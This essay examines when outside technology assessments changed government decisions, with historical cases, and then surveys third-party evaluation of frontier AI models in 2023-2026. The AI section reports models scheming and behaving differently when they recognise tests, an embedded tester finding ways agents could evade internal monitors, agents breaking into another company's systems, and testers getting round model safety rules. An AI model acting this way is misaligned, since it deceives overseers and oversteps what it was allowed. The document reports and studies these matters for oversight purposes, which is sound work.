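The 2014 pause applied only to new federal money. The government could only encourage other researchers to stop. Some foreign laboratories, including Fouchier's, receive federal money, but many American experiments do not use it. In 2022 Boston University faced criticism for an experiment with an altered Covid-19 virus. University officials said the federal rules did not cover the experiment because the government had not funded it, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*.

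Containment rules sent some recombinant DNA work abroad. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to copy the human insulin gene needed a P4 laboratory and borrowed one at Porton Down, a British military research centre. The attempt failed. A rival group working with the company Genentech had already succeeded by making the gene chemically, which required much less containment.

There is much less evidence about gain-of-function research. Scientists have warned that it would move to countries with weaker rules, but nobody seems to have counted the projects that moved. Undark's interviews suggest that some American researchers gave it up. Seema Lakdawala, a flu researcher, cut back her work with dangerous pathogens when she started her own laboratory in 2015. Two years later, campus police confiscated a shipment of weakened viruses from her, and the FBI telephoned.

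The 2026 policy goes somewhat further than the 2014 pause. Universities that take federal money for biology must now report dangerous experiments paid for by anyone else. The policy only encourages laboratories with no federal money to follow similar procedures. According to a footnote, stopping their work would require a new law.

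## The conditions under which assessment changed decisions

How much a programme depended on government money may explain why adverse findings ended some programmes and barely affected others. A privately funded laboratory could lawfully ignore the 2014 pause on virus research, but Boeing could not continue its airliner once Congress stopped paying for it.

| Case | Outcome | Who could stop it | What assessors could see | Were the findings public? | What else pushed the same way |
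|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticide spraying, 1963 | Reshaping | President and agencies | Evidence from officials, firms and Rachel Carson | Yes | Public alarm after *Silent Spring* |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Halt | President | Secret information | No, the advice was private | Reasons outside the panel's study |
| American airliner, 1971 | Halt | President; Congress each year | Official files for Garwin's panel, public papers for Shurcliff | Partly | Tight budget, environmental movement |
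| Missile defence, 1967–76 | Reshaping, then halt | President; Congress each year | Secret data for official advisers, published figures for local critics | Largely | Suburban protests, arms treaty |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Pause, then reshaping | The researchers, later NIH | Their own experiments | Yes | Fear of lawsuits |
| Clinch River reactor, 1983 | Halt | Congress each year | Cost estimates, uranium forecasts | Yes | Slow growth in electricity demand, dislike of subsidies |
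| Strategic Defense Initiative, 1984–93 | Reshaping | President; Congress each year | Secret briefings | Mostly | Federal deficit, Soviet collapse |
| Super Collider, 1993 | Halt | Congress each year | Magnet designs, cost records | Yes | Federal deficit, little support outside Texas |
| Nuclear earth penetrator, 2005 | Halt, with similar work since | Congress, chiefly one subcommittee chairman | Weapons laboratories' calculations | Yes | Worry about proliferation, a budget bargain |
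| Gain-of-function research, 2014 | 38-month pause, then reshaping | Federal funders | Laboratory practice, patchy accident records | Yes | Accidents at federal laboratories |
| Concorde | No effect | British and French governments | Officials' cost forecasts | Partly | Very little |

Seven conditions might explain these outcomes. The evidence for a condition is weaker if assessment changed a decision without it, or if the condition was present and the decision stayed the same. A body able to stop the programme and allies with their own reasons to stop it are the best supported by that test. The other five conditions mattered in some cases but not in others.

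### A body able to stop the programme

The airliner is the best evidence for this condition. The FAA was sponsoring the project, so it had no wish to enforce Kennedy's limits. Congress could refuse the money, and once it took much the same objections seriously, they helped to end the project.

The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA is harder to explain, because no authority imposed it. Scientists stopped the experiments at the request of colleagues who had no power over them. Those who stopped expected to lose only a few months and had no factories or contracts at stake. A programme's sponsor usually has much more to lose, so voluntary restraint of this kind is probably rare.

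The power to stop a programme is not enough for an assessment to change a decision. Congress had that power over Clinch River but kept funding it for six years after the Ford-MITRE study. Very few people may hold this power. David Hobson, a subcommittee chairman, cut off funding for the nuclear earth penetrator after both chambers had voted to keep it.

### Access to real designs and data

Sponsors of the supersonic airliner described the aircraft they hoped to have, while critics attacked the one Boeing had designed. *The Supersonic Transport* calls this contrast common in debates about new technology. Garwin's knowledge of the official files helped him compare the two.

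The same dispute also provides the case that fits this condition least well. William Shurcliff, perhaps the most effective of the scientists who campaigned against the airliner, used only public information. So did the Chicago physicists who opposed missile sites in their suburbs.

Outsiders can estimate a sonic boom from an aircraft's size, speed and height, and can tell from an interceptor's published range that it need not be based near a city. They find it much harder to judge whether a swing wing will be too heavy or what thousands of magnets will cost. Inside access therefore seems to matter more for judging whether a technology will work and what it will cost than for judging harms that the public will hear or live beside.

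### Publication

Safeguard is the best evidence that publishing an assessment matters, because similar doubts circulated both privately and publicly. Nixon kept asking for more missile sites despite the private warnings, but senators who had heard the objections in open hearings refused to fund some of those sites.

The main difficulty for the view that publication matters is Nixon's decision to add toxins to his ban on biological weapons, which followed private advice. Such advice can evidently work when the recipient is already inclined to act, but publication matters more when the recipient would rather ignore the advice.

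von Hippel and Primack (1972) gave a general explanation. The executive branch, they argued, exploits its scientific advisers for political advantage while concealing much of what they have told it. In *Advice and Dissent* they compared the executive and Congress to opponents in a lawsuit where one side has nearly all the lawyers. Advisers tended to protect the agency they advised, as a lawyer protects a client. Primack and von Hippel thought advisers owed their first loyalty to the nation. They wanted scientists to commit themselves to "public interest science", which included taking technical criticism to Congress and the public.

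If von Hippel and Primack are right, private warnings will often fail where public ones would have succeeded. The airliner and missile defence cases fit this well. The Strategic Defense Initiative fits less well, because it lasted ten years even though physicists, congressional analysts and David Parnas all criticised it in print. Von Hippel and Primack did say that success also required skill and favourable circumstances, which is sensible but makes their theory hard to refute.

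A programme's sponsors can also recruit scientists to defend it. After the Senate voted against the airliner in December 1970, Nixon's new science adviser, Edward David, and 34 prominent scientists and engineers issued a statement supporting the aircraft. Officials also responded to unfavourable studies by commissioning other studies to criticise or replace them.

### A claim that people can check before deployment

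Sonic booms were unusually easy to test because military aircraft could already produce them, as they did over Oklahoma City. But nobody could fully test the software for Reagan's missile defence without a nuclear war, and the programme continued despite Parnas's warning.

Recombinant DNA is the most troubling case here, because biologists stopped work before they could check how dangerous it was. The dispute over gain-of-function research was similar. The two sides' estimates of the yearly chance of an outbreak differed by a factor of at least three million, and the funding pause lasted more than three years.

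Whether an assessment changes a decision depends heavily on whether work continues during the dispute. If work continues by default, critics need evidence strong enough to stop it, but once it has stopped, its supporters need evidence strong enough to restart it. A warning that nobody can check is therefore much more effective during a pause.

Even a claim that people can check may not settle a dispute. In *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, Sarewitz (2004) argues that good research can prolong one, because a complicated problem involves far more facts than anyone can use, and people with different aims can each assemble a respectable case from them. He calls this an "excess of objectivity".

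Sarewitz's main example is the American presidential election of 2000, which depended on Florida. The certified margin there was 537 votes, and the count left out more than 175,000 ballots that seemed to show no choice or more than one. Sarewitz imagines handing the problem to experts. Statisticians would model the voting machines' errors, psychologists would study confusing ballots, and materials scientists would examine how the paper tore. They would still need a rule for what counted as a vote, and an unofficial recount showed that either candidate could have won, depending on the rule. The legal process settled the election in 36 days without establishing the true count.

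Sarewitz also thinks scientists' training affects which facts they consider important. In 2001 Ignacio Chapela and David Quist reported that genes from engineered maize had entered native varieties in Mexico. Wayne Parrott, who engineered crops, dismissed the paper because of its laboratory methods. Allison Snow, who studied how genes spread between plants, also saw flaws in it but thought its first half was well supported.

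On this view, more research will not end a dispute between people who want different things. The argument over how many missile silos would survive an attack fits this view, but research did largely settle whether the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was dangerous.

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. draws a distinction that helps explain the difference. As *Autism Scientists' Reflections on the Opportunities and Challenges of Public Engagement* summarises it, people in the path of a tornado all want to avoid it, so they can use science to decide what to do. People who disagree about abortion have different values, and more science is unlikely to lead them to agree. Most biologists in the 1970s wanted to continue their research safely, which made their problem more like the tornado.

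Sarewitz concludes that politicians should settle the conflict over values before they look to science for help. This is hard in practice because people often work out what they value by learning what a project will cost and whom it will disturb. In *Response to Lövbrand and Öberg* (2005), Sarewitz and Pielke concede that recognising how facts and values mix "does not get us very far toward practical alternatives".

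### Allies with their own reasons to stop

Clinch River is the best case for the importance of allies, because Congress ended the reactor only after fiscal conservatives had joined the environmentalists.

The Eastport group is the main exception, because it changed the software design of the Strategic Defense Initiative without the support of a public campaign. Assessors seem to need allies to end a large public programme but not to redesign one.

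David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, and Colin Reeve doubted that science settles policy. Grundmann (2016), in *The Problem of Expertise in Knowledge Societies*, describes their study of disputes over leaded petrol, IQ tests and smoking. In their account, policymakers who already agreed used research to justify what they had decided. If policymakers disagreed, each side's experts attacked the other's evidence and the technical debate went on indefinitely.

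Collingridge and Reeve thought research could still be useful when studies cancelled each other out, because policymakers would then have to choose something that made sense whichever study was right. They called this role "the ironic one of preventing policy being formulated around some technical conclusions". In *The Limits of Science for Policy*, Collingridge questioned whether a dispute between workers and managers over a dangerous chemical differed much from one over farm subsidies.

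Their theory implies that interests and budgets will drive decisions while experts supply the justifications. The Super Collider fits well, since Congress cancelled it without disputing the quality of its physics. In public health, *Termination of the leprosy isolation policy in the US and Japan* similarly finds that political skill did more than scientific arguments to turn an existing scientific consensus into a new policy.

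Grundmann objects that Collingridge and Reeve's theory is too rigid. Governments sometimes do reach a decision after a long technical dispute, and new evidence can upset a policy that everyone had accepted. The pesticide report is a good example, because federal officials were committed to mass spraying before it appeared. Smoking also fits their theory poorly, since governments have restricted it largely because of medical evidence.

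### A weak argument from foreign rivalry

The airliner is the best evidence for this condition. Kennedy went ahead with it because of Concorde, but by 1969 officials doubted that Concorde would succeed. The threat of foreign competition had therefore weakened, while the economic objections had stayed much the same.

The economist George Eads reminded Congress that it had heard the same argument just after the Second World War, when a British jet airliner, the Comet, seemed to threaten American manufacturers and supporters asked for public money to develop a competitor. The Comet proved expensive to operate, and several broke up in flight. Concorde did no better commercially, and only 14 entered airline service.

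Biological weapons are the hardest case for this condition. Nixon renounced them during the Cold War without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. However, the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so it gave up little by acting alone. Under the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, neither country had to act alone, because each could accept limits on condition that the other did too.

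### Timing before large commitments

Denmark's citizens' panel on genetic engineering is the best evidence that early advice is easier to follow, because the research programme it influenced had not yet begun.

Safeguard is the worst fit for the pattern of early advice changing decisions, because the government closed the North Dakota site after paying to build it. Early advice can also fail, as when Kennedy received the discouraging market study of the airliner.

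Collingridge gave the best-known account of this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in 1980. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his argument that people can control a technology early on but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a new technology is still changing, and that many of its effects appear only after people have built it, spread it and come to depend on it.

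Collingridge recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes people could correct quickly and cheaply. He was wary of projects that took a long time to build, came in large units, needed a lot of capital and depended on specialised infrastructure.

Suppose a region expects to need 1,000 megawatts of new electricity. One large power station would cost $5 billion and be useless until finished. Fifty small ones would cost $120 million each, or $6 billion in total. If demand turns out to be half the forecast, the region can stop after 25 small stations, having spent $3 billion, $2 billion less than the large one would cost. If the forecast is right, the small stations cost $1 billion more. The small stations are cheaper on average if the chance of the lower demand is more than one in three.

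Collingridge also thought rivalry made technology harder to control, because competitors concentrate on improving the same technology and stop considering alternatives. He also distrusted dominant experts. Genus and Stirling describe how Kehoe, the leading authority on lead in the 1930s, influenced the field so strongly that his findings led to a mistaken safety limit.

The dilemma implies that large projects will be hard to stop by the time their faults are clear. Concorde fits this pattern. The biological pauses are also consistent with it, because stopping a laboratory experiment early costs relatively little. The American airliner fits only in part, because officials knew about the sonic boom and the doubtful economics from the start. Ignorance therefore does not explain why they continued. The danger to ozone from nitrogen oxides is a better example of a fault found late, since it became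 clear only after Congress had voted.

Collingridge's dilemma also applies less to programmes that need new money each year. Ending the Super Collider was wasteful, but Congress did not have to dismantle anything people relied on. Genus and Stirling note a different gap in Collingridge's work. He wanted people affected by a technology to have a say, but he did not explain how to identify them or give them real influence.

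### Whose judgement people accept

The same finding can carry more weight from one adviser than from another. Jasanoff (2005), in *Judgment Under Siege*, argues that governments usually need experts' judgement on uncertain questions that no single discipline covers, as well as established facts, so people have to decide whose judgement to trust. She thinks that decision depends on the knowledge, the experts and the institution through which they advise. In her view, Americans worry too much about whether the science is good and too little about the institution.

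Jasanoff argues in *Expertise and Regulatory Science* that no fixed line separates science from policy, and that people draw one in the course of giving advice. Her earlier article, *Contested Boundaries in Policy-Relevant Science*, describes the struggle over that line. Critics take apart the evidence for a regulation, and officials then have to rebuild a plausible scientific case for it. Scientists, officials and interest groups all argue about what counts as science because they want a say in how to interpret it.

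If Jasanoff is right, a trusted body should be able to settle a dispute that correct calculations alone cannot. The Cambridge review board, whose members did no scientific research, fits this claim well. By contrast, the procedure of the Operations Research Society's inquiry into the missile debate gave the critics good reason to reject even its correct findings.

Trust was not enough for an assessment to change decisions. Members of both parties respected the Office of Technology Assessment, but Congress could ignore its reports, as Bimber pointed out. An official position was not always necessary, since Shurcliff was very influential without one.

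### Which programmes get studied

People write books about programmes that Congress dramatically cancelled, but seldom about programmes that continued after a critical report. Suppose outside experts criticise 200 programmes and governments halt 20 of them. If historians study 15 of the halted programmes and only 5 of the survivors, 75% of the programmes they study will have been halted, compared with 10% of all those criticised.

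This also makes it hard to test the conditions. Even if experts had published their findings in 12 of the 15 famous halts, publication would explain very little if they had published just as often about the 180 programmes that survived.

The cases are also less independent than they look. Richard Garwin took part in six of the eleven cases in the table, and ten of the eleven are mainly American. Congress can refuse a president's spending requests every year, whereas a British government with a parliamentary majority can usually get its budget passed. Some of the historians had taken part in the cases they described. Primack and von Hippel wanted more scientists to speak publicly, and called the cases they chose "success stories".

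The table also has too few cases to separate the possible explanations. It has eleven, while seven conditions that can each be present or absent give 128 combinations. The table can show that some simple rules are wrong, but it cannot give the odds that the next adverse finding will stop a programme.

### Stopping something worth having

The famous cases may also make stopping a programme look wiser than it is. People can see the damage and the cost when a government builds a bad technology, but they rarely learn what they lost when it stops a good one.

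The Super Collider is a partial exception, because CERN's discovery of the Higgs boson showed that the science was worth doing. The discovery does not prove that the Super Collider would have been worth $11 billion to the United States, and nobody knows what else that more powerful machine might have found.

A rule can also outlast the danger that justified it. The 1972 ban on civil supersonic flight over the United States applied no matter how quiet an aircraft sounded from the ground, so companies had little reason to develop quieter supersonic airliners for domestic routes. A limit on noise would have let them find out whether such aircraft could make money. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban.

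Permanently banning recombinant DNA in 1974 would have been a much larger mistake. Bacteria modified with this technique now make human insulin. A ban would also have prevented some of the research that showed the early fears were exaggerated, so people might never have discovered the error.

Temporary pauses can reduce this risk. Suppose a technology has a 90% chance of bringing $4 billion in benefits and a 10% chance of causing $50 billion in harm. Going ahead would lose $1.4 billion on average, and a permanent ban would gain nothing. If a $200 million study could reliably show which outcome to expect, pausing for it would gain $3.4 billion on average.

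But the calculation assumes that the study gives a clear answer and that the pause ends on time, and most of the biological pauses overran.

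## Outside evaluation of frontier AI and how companies responded, 2023 to 2026

Frontier AI has a fuller record than the historical cases, which overrepresent programmes that ended. In 2026 researchers counted published findings about AI models and looked for a company's response to each serious one. They found a clear public response to about one in seven.

### Who tests the models

In a third-party evaluation, an outside organisation tests an AI model or a developer's safeguards. Britain and the United States both have government bodies that do this. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the institute's evaluation team as one of the largest in the world. The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce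 Department.

Most of the other evaluators are small private groups. METR, a Californian non-profit, is best known for measuring how long a task AI models can complete on their own. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive the people who made them. In 2026 it examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, sabotage and scheming, according to its *Scheming research*. A scheming model pretends to share its developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. Other groups specialise in particular dangers, as SecureBio does in biological weapons.

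### What a test before release involves

Evaluators usually give a model questions or tasks and analyse what it does. Some tests measure what the model can do, for example in hacking or biology, and others check for bad behaviour such as lying. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a cycle in which developers test a model, fix the problems they find and test again before deciding whether to release it. Outside evaluators can join at any point, but most have joined near the end.

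METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows what outside evaluators typically get to see. OpenAI let METR use the final model over the internet, along with a version that lacked the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI updated its replies to a questionnaire about risk. OpenAI did not offer training data or access to its internal systems.

METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its post that it had signed a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR could choose its methods freely, but the approval requirement meant OpenAI could hold back the result.

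Other developers have kept similar rights. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaigning group that grades AI companies on safety, recorded one arrangement under which evaluators could publish their findings after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted them. The company also wrote its own summary of the findings. The models evaluators receive can also differ from those released to the public. OpenAI told the institute that it had given testers of its o3 model both early versions and final release candidates.

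The industry has a fairly modest view of what these tests are for. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a body that represents leading developers, wrote that outside assessments can confirm a developer's claims about safety and add independent methods. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes their purpose in much the same way. Developers do not normally ask METR whether they should build a model, whereas Nixon asked Garwin's panel whether the government should continue the supersonic airliner.

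The tests also have scientific limits. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, called the state of such testing "a mess." Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that results are very hard to generalise beyond the situations tested. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains that many early tests treated models as chatbots answering a user. Newer models use tools, work for hours and sometimes work with each other, which means many more things can affect a result.

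These limits weaken an evaluator's position. A clean result does not prove that a model is safe, and a developer that dislikes a bad result can reasonably ask whether the behaviour would occur outside the test.

### Who pays

Developers still run most of the evaluations they report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) covered 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's tests and safeguards. It traced 519 evaluations to the organisations that ran them and to those organisations' funders. Developers ran 68% of the evaluations themselves, which leaves about 166 outside evaluations, or roughly two per system card.

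The same few outside evaluators appeared in the system cards of several developers. Their funding came from a small group of charities, companies and governments, and was more concentrated than chance would explain. Some evaluators received money from developers whose models they helped evaluate. The mapping of these financial ties could include only funding that evaluators and funders had disclosed, so it may have missed others.

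OpenAI pays some evaluators in cash and others in cheap computing time, according to a summary of its policy by Stan Ventures. OpenAI promises that payment never depends on whether the results are favourable. This removes the most obvious incentive to go easy on the company, but evaluators who want to test the next model still have a reason to stay on good terms with it. NPR found that without uniform rules, evaluators face a "lopsided power dynamic" and possible conflicts of interest.

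Some evaluators have other income. METR relies mostly on donations, and the British institute has contracted Apollo Research to develop tests for deception. Evaluators have also proposed minimum conditions for their work. These cover access to models, pay that depends on results, and when an evaluator should step aside because of a conflict of interest (*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, 2026).

### What happened to 211 adverse findings

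On 18 November 2026 Harvard's Belfer Center published the most thorough count so far of how companies respond. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The figures below come from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*

| What they counted | Number |
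|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings in those reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant findings without a clear public response from the company | 154 |
| Adverse findings that policymakers took up | 40 |
| Cases in which policymakers took binding action | 1 |

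To count as adverse, a finding had to rest on evidence about a particular model or developer and describe something that could be a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. These published policies set out which capabilities or risks call for which safeguards, or for a stop. Using these frameworks was sensible because a company cannot easily dismiss a danger that developers themselves have named. Casper's team then applied criteria for significant risk that it had fixed in advance, which left 179 findings.

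Companies had given no clear public response to 154 of the 179 adverse findings, or 86%. That percentage excludes the more than four-fifths of the evaluators' 1,120 findings that did not count as adverse, many of which would have needed no response.

A company's action counted as a response only if it was a specific change in proportion to the risk, such as altering the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and if the company documented it publicly and explicitly credited the finding. Suppose a university group shows that a model gives dangerous advice when users write in Welsh. If the company fixes this within a week but announces "improved multilingual safety" without crediting the finding, the finding is still counted among the 154 that did not receive a response under this definition.

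Policymakers took up only 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case was binding.

Casper's team also compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that formal procedures for access, response, repair, checking and follow-up would make companies respond more consistently. The comparison is useful because developers can usually choose not to reply to a critical paper from a university, and it focuses on what happens after evaluators deliver their findings rather than on the quality of those findings.

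### Changes that nobody announced

The main weakness of the Belfer count is that companies may act on a finding without saying so, or without crediting the evaluator. They have reason to keep quiet, since announcing a repair means admitting a fault and may show attackers where to look. Also, if a company fixes a problem before launch, the evaluator's public report may describe only the repaired model.

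British officials say that such repairs are routine. When AISI published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that it worked directly with developers to find and fix weaknesses before systems were widely used. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models, though they could still bypass every system they tested. This result fits Narayan's account and shows that developers were improving their safeguards. But developers also run many tests of their own, so the improvement does not show how much the outside testers contributed.

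The 25 documented responses cover 14% of the 179 problems, but companies may have fixed others without announcing it. If they fixed half of the remaining 154, they acted on 102 problems, or 57%. The public record is not enough to tell whether the true rate is closer to 14% or 57%.

The count may be unfair to companies in other ways. They had only about three months to answer the newest findings before the study appeared, and some older findings probably concerned models they had already replaced. But a company that credited an evaluator may have planned the change anyway, and a documented repair does not always work. The safest conclusion is that outsiders usually cannot tell whether a company has dealt with a serious finding.

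In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo developed tests for hidden misbehaviour and found signs of scheming in models from several companies. These findings led OpenAI to train versions of its own models to reason about rules against covert action before doing a task. In one of them, o3, the rate of covert actions in the tests fell from 13% to 0.4%.

The fall is large, but some of it may reflect models getting better at recognising tests, since the same research found that they may behave differently when they do. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) calls the technique an early method. The finding therefore changed experimental versions of the models more clearly than the versions in public use. Apollo had also worked with OpenAI to design the tests, much as the Eastport group had worked for the sponsor of the missile defence software it criticised.

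### Evaluators inside the company

Testing a model over the internet reveals little about how its developer uses it. Developers increasingly give their most capable models internal work such as writing code and running experiments, often before the public can use them. The risk then depends partly on which systems a model can reach and whether anyone would notice it misbehaving.

In an embedded assessment, the evaluators work inside the developer and have access to its internal systems, people and documents. Inspectors have long worked this way in nuclear power stations, banks and meat plants. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the idea could apply to AI. Most of the team work at GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. Casper and Reuel co-wrote both this paper and the Belfer study, so the two are not entirely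 independent.

METR carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some, but not all, of the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The tester looked for ways an agent could misbehave without setting off an alarm, and found several weaknesses that the company had not known about.

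The second assessment came after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research spent six days on site at OpenAI in July and August investigating how the agents had done it. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had far more records than they could read, so they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

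### GovAI's proposals

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the same access as a developer's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers, who study whether models act as their developers intend. Evaluators could ask for anything else they needed, and a developer that refused would have to give a specific reason. The assessments would run continuously and cover at least how the developer monitors its internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and the models' alignment.

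**Disclosure.** Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer could read it first and redact sensitive information, but the evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. This is meant to prevent companies from hiding embarrassing findings by calling them confidential.

A named senior employee would have to answer for the company's response, and the company would publish a plan for carrying out the recommendations it accepted. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the practice matured, evaluators would take the worst cases to a government body if all other steps had failed.

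The evaluators could not stop a model at any stage of this process, but they could make it much harder for directors and officials to claim later that nobody had told them.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that companies would face costs and risks. Evaluators working inside a developer will see trade secrets, sometimes by accident, and may find things that lead to lawsuits. The paper suggests supervising the evaluators, limiting what they can take away and making them wait before joining a competitor. Most of these protections also give the company some control over its evaluators, so their independence depends heavily on the details of each agreement.

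### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators on a continuing basis. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access." On 16 November OpenAI announced a first phase with four organisations, offering them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and conversations with staff (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

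| Evaluator | What it would examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; agreed claims, models and periods only |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; a broader study of monitoring still under discussion |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
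| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire would publish some findings |

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's study was narrower than the survey METR had proposed. It planned a second study with Transluce, which would run for about eight weeks in early 2027 with more access.

Apollo's terms are the best documented. OpenAI could withhold information if sharing it was technically impractical, created a security risk or exposed intellectual property, but it agreed not to withhold anything merely because it was unfavourable. OpenAI would choose which employees Apollo could talk to about confidential matters, although Apollo could suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

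Apollo planned to publish two reports that would include the questions it had been unable to answer. OpenAI could ask it to remove confidential information, even the evidence for a conclusion, and Apollo could then explain how the redactions affected that conclusion. Apollo could not publish what employees told it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirmed the information or Apollo could establish it independently.

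Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that an important monitor was switched off for two weeks. If Apollo can find the gap in the logs, it can report the lapse. If OpenAI has withheld those logs on security grounds and also refuses to confirm the engineer's account, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and that this limits its conclusions. Readers would learn that there might be a problem, but not that the monitor had been off.

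Zvi Mowshowitz, who reproduces many of these terms in his newsletter thezvi, welcomed the agreements as voluntary progress with credible evaluators, but thought they fell well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators could not read OpenAI's internal messages, and none of the four was responsible for checking whether the company followed its own safety commitments. He also thought Goodfire's role looked more like contract work for OpenAI than an assessment of it.

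Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed called the terms a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that during his last week he heard outside evaluators negotiate over small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" The three had a grievance against the company, but OpenAI's description of the agreements supports their main point. Transluce also said its access was not comparable to an employee's.

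### Apollo's complaint

Apollo wanted access equal to an employee's, including to records that a developer might prefer to hide, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. It had never claimed that the pilot met this standard. It accepted less access as a first step, partly because OpenAI had agreed to let Apollo describe the limits in public.

In early December Apollo used that freedom when its head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote on social media that OpenAI was treating the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training", as quoted in EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety non-profit, argued in a memo that Apollo had too little access and would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

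Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said that evaluators had access to the company's largest training run so far, including its transcripts and monitors, that they could talk to staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Chen was disappointed that someone had tried to influence the company's decisions while the two sides were still talking. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) notes that neither side publicly named a request that OpenAI had refused, and that OpenAI did not say which part of Meinke's statement was wrong.

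The two accounts may well describe the same access. Chen was referring to a reinforcement learning run, one stage in training a model, which fits Meinke's description fairly closely. They mainly disagreed about whether this access was a reasonable start or far too little for the task.

Apollo's task makes narrow access a serious problem. It was supposed to assess four claims:

- training had not given models an incentive to subvert their developers' control
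- strong tests did not bring out such behaviour
- models had not attempted it during internal use
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it

One clear counterexample could disprove the claim about internal use, but to support it Apollo would need to see a large share of what the models had done.

If OpenAI's models attempted subversion in one of every 100,000 internal tasks, there would be 100 attempts in 10 million tasks. If Apollo examined 50,000 of those tasks at random, it would have about a 61% chance of seeing no attempts, even if it could recognise every one. Finding nothing would then be weak evidence that nothing had happened. Limited access therefore weakens a reassuring conclusion more than an adverse one, so OpenAI had its own good reason to want Apollo to see more.

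### The British institute's lost access

AISI does not need money from developers, and Bloomberg describes it as the best-funded government body of its kind. But it tests models under voluntary agreements, and it lost access to some models in September 2026.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to the UK's AISI. This was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had kept the model from every organisation outside the United States, and that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

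Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* links the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (carried by Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

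The stated reason was security. American officials wanted to review the models and protect their own country's systems before sharing the models with partners. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes one official as saying that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". AISI's early access to Astra may be consistent with that policy, because American testers could have gone first. The official's statement suggests that the request was about whose government tested a model first. Nobody publicly accused AISI of doing its work badly or leaking anything.

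LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 at the White House's request, but Anthropic said only that the model was available to a set of American organisations.

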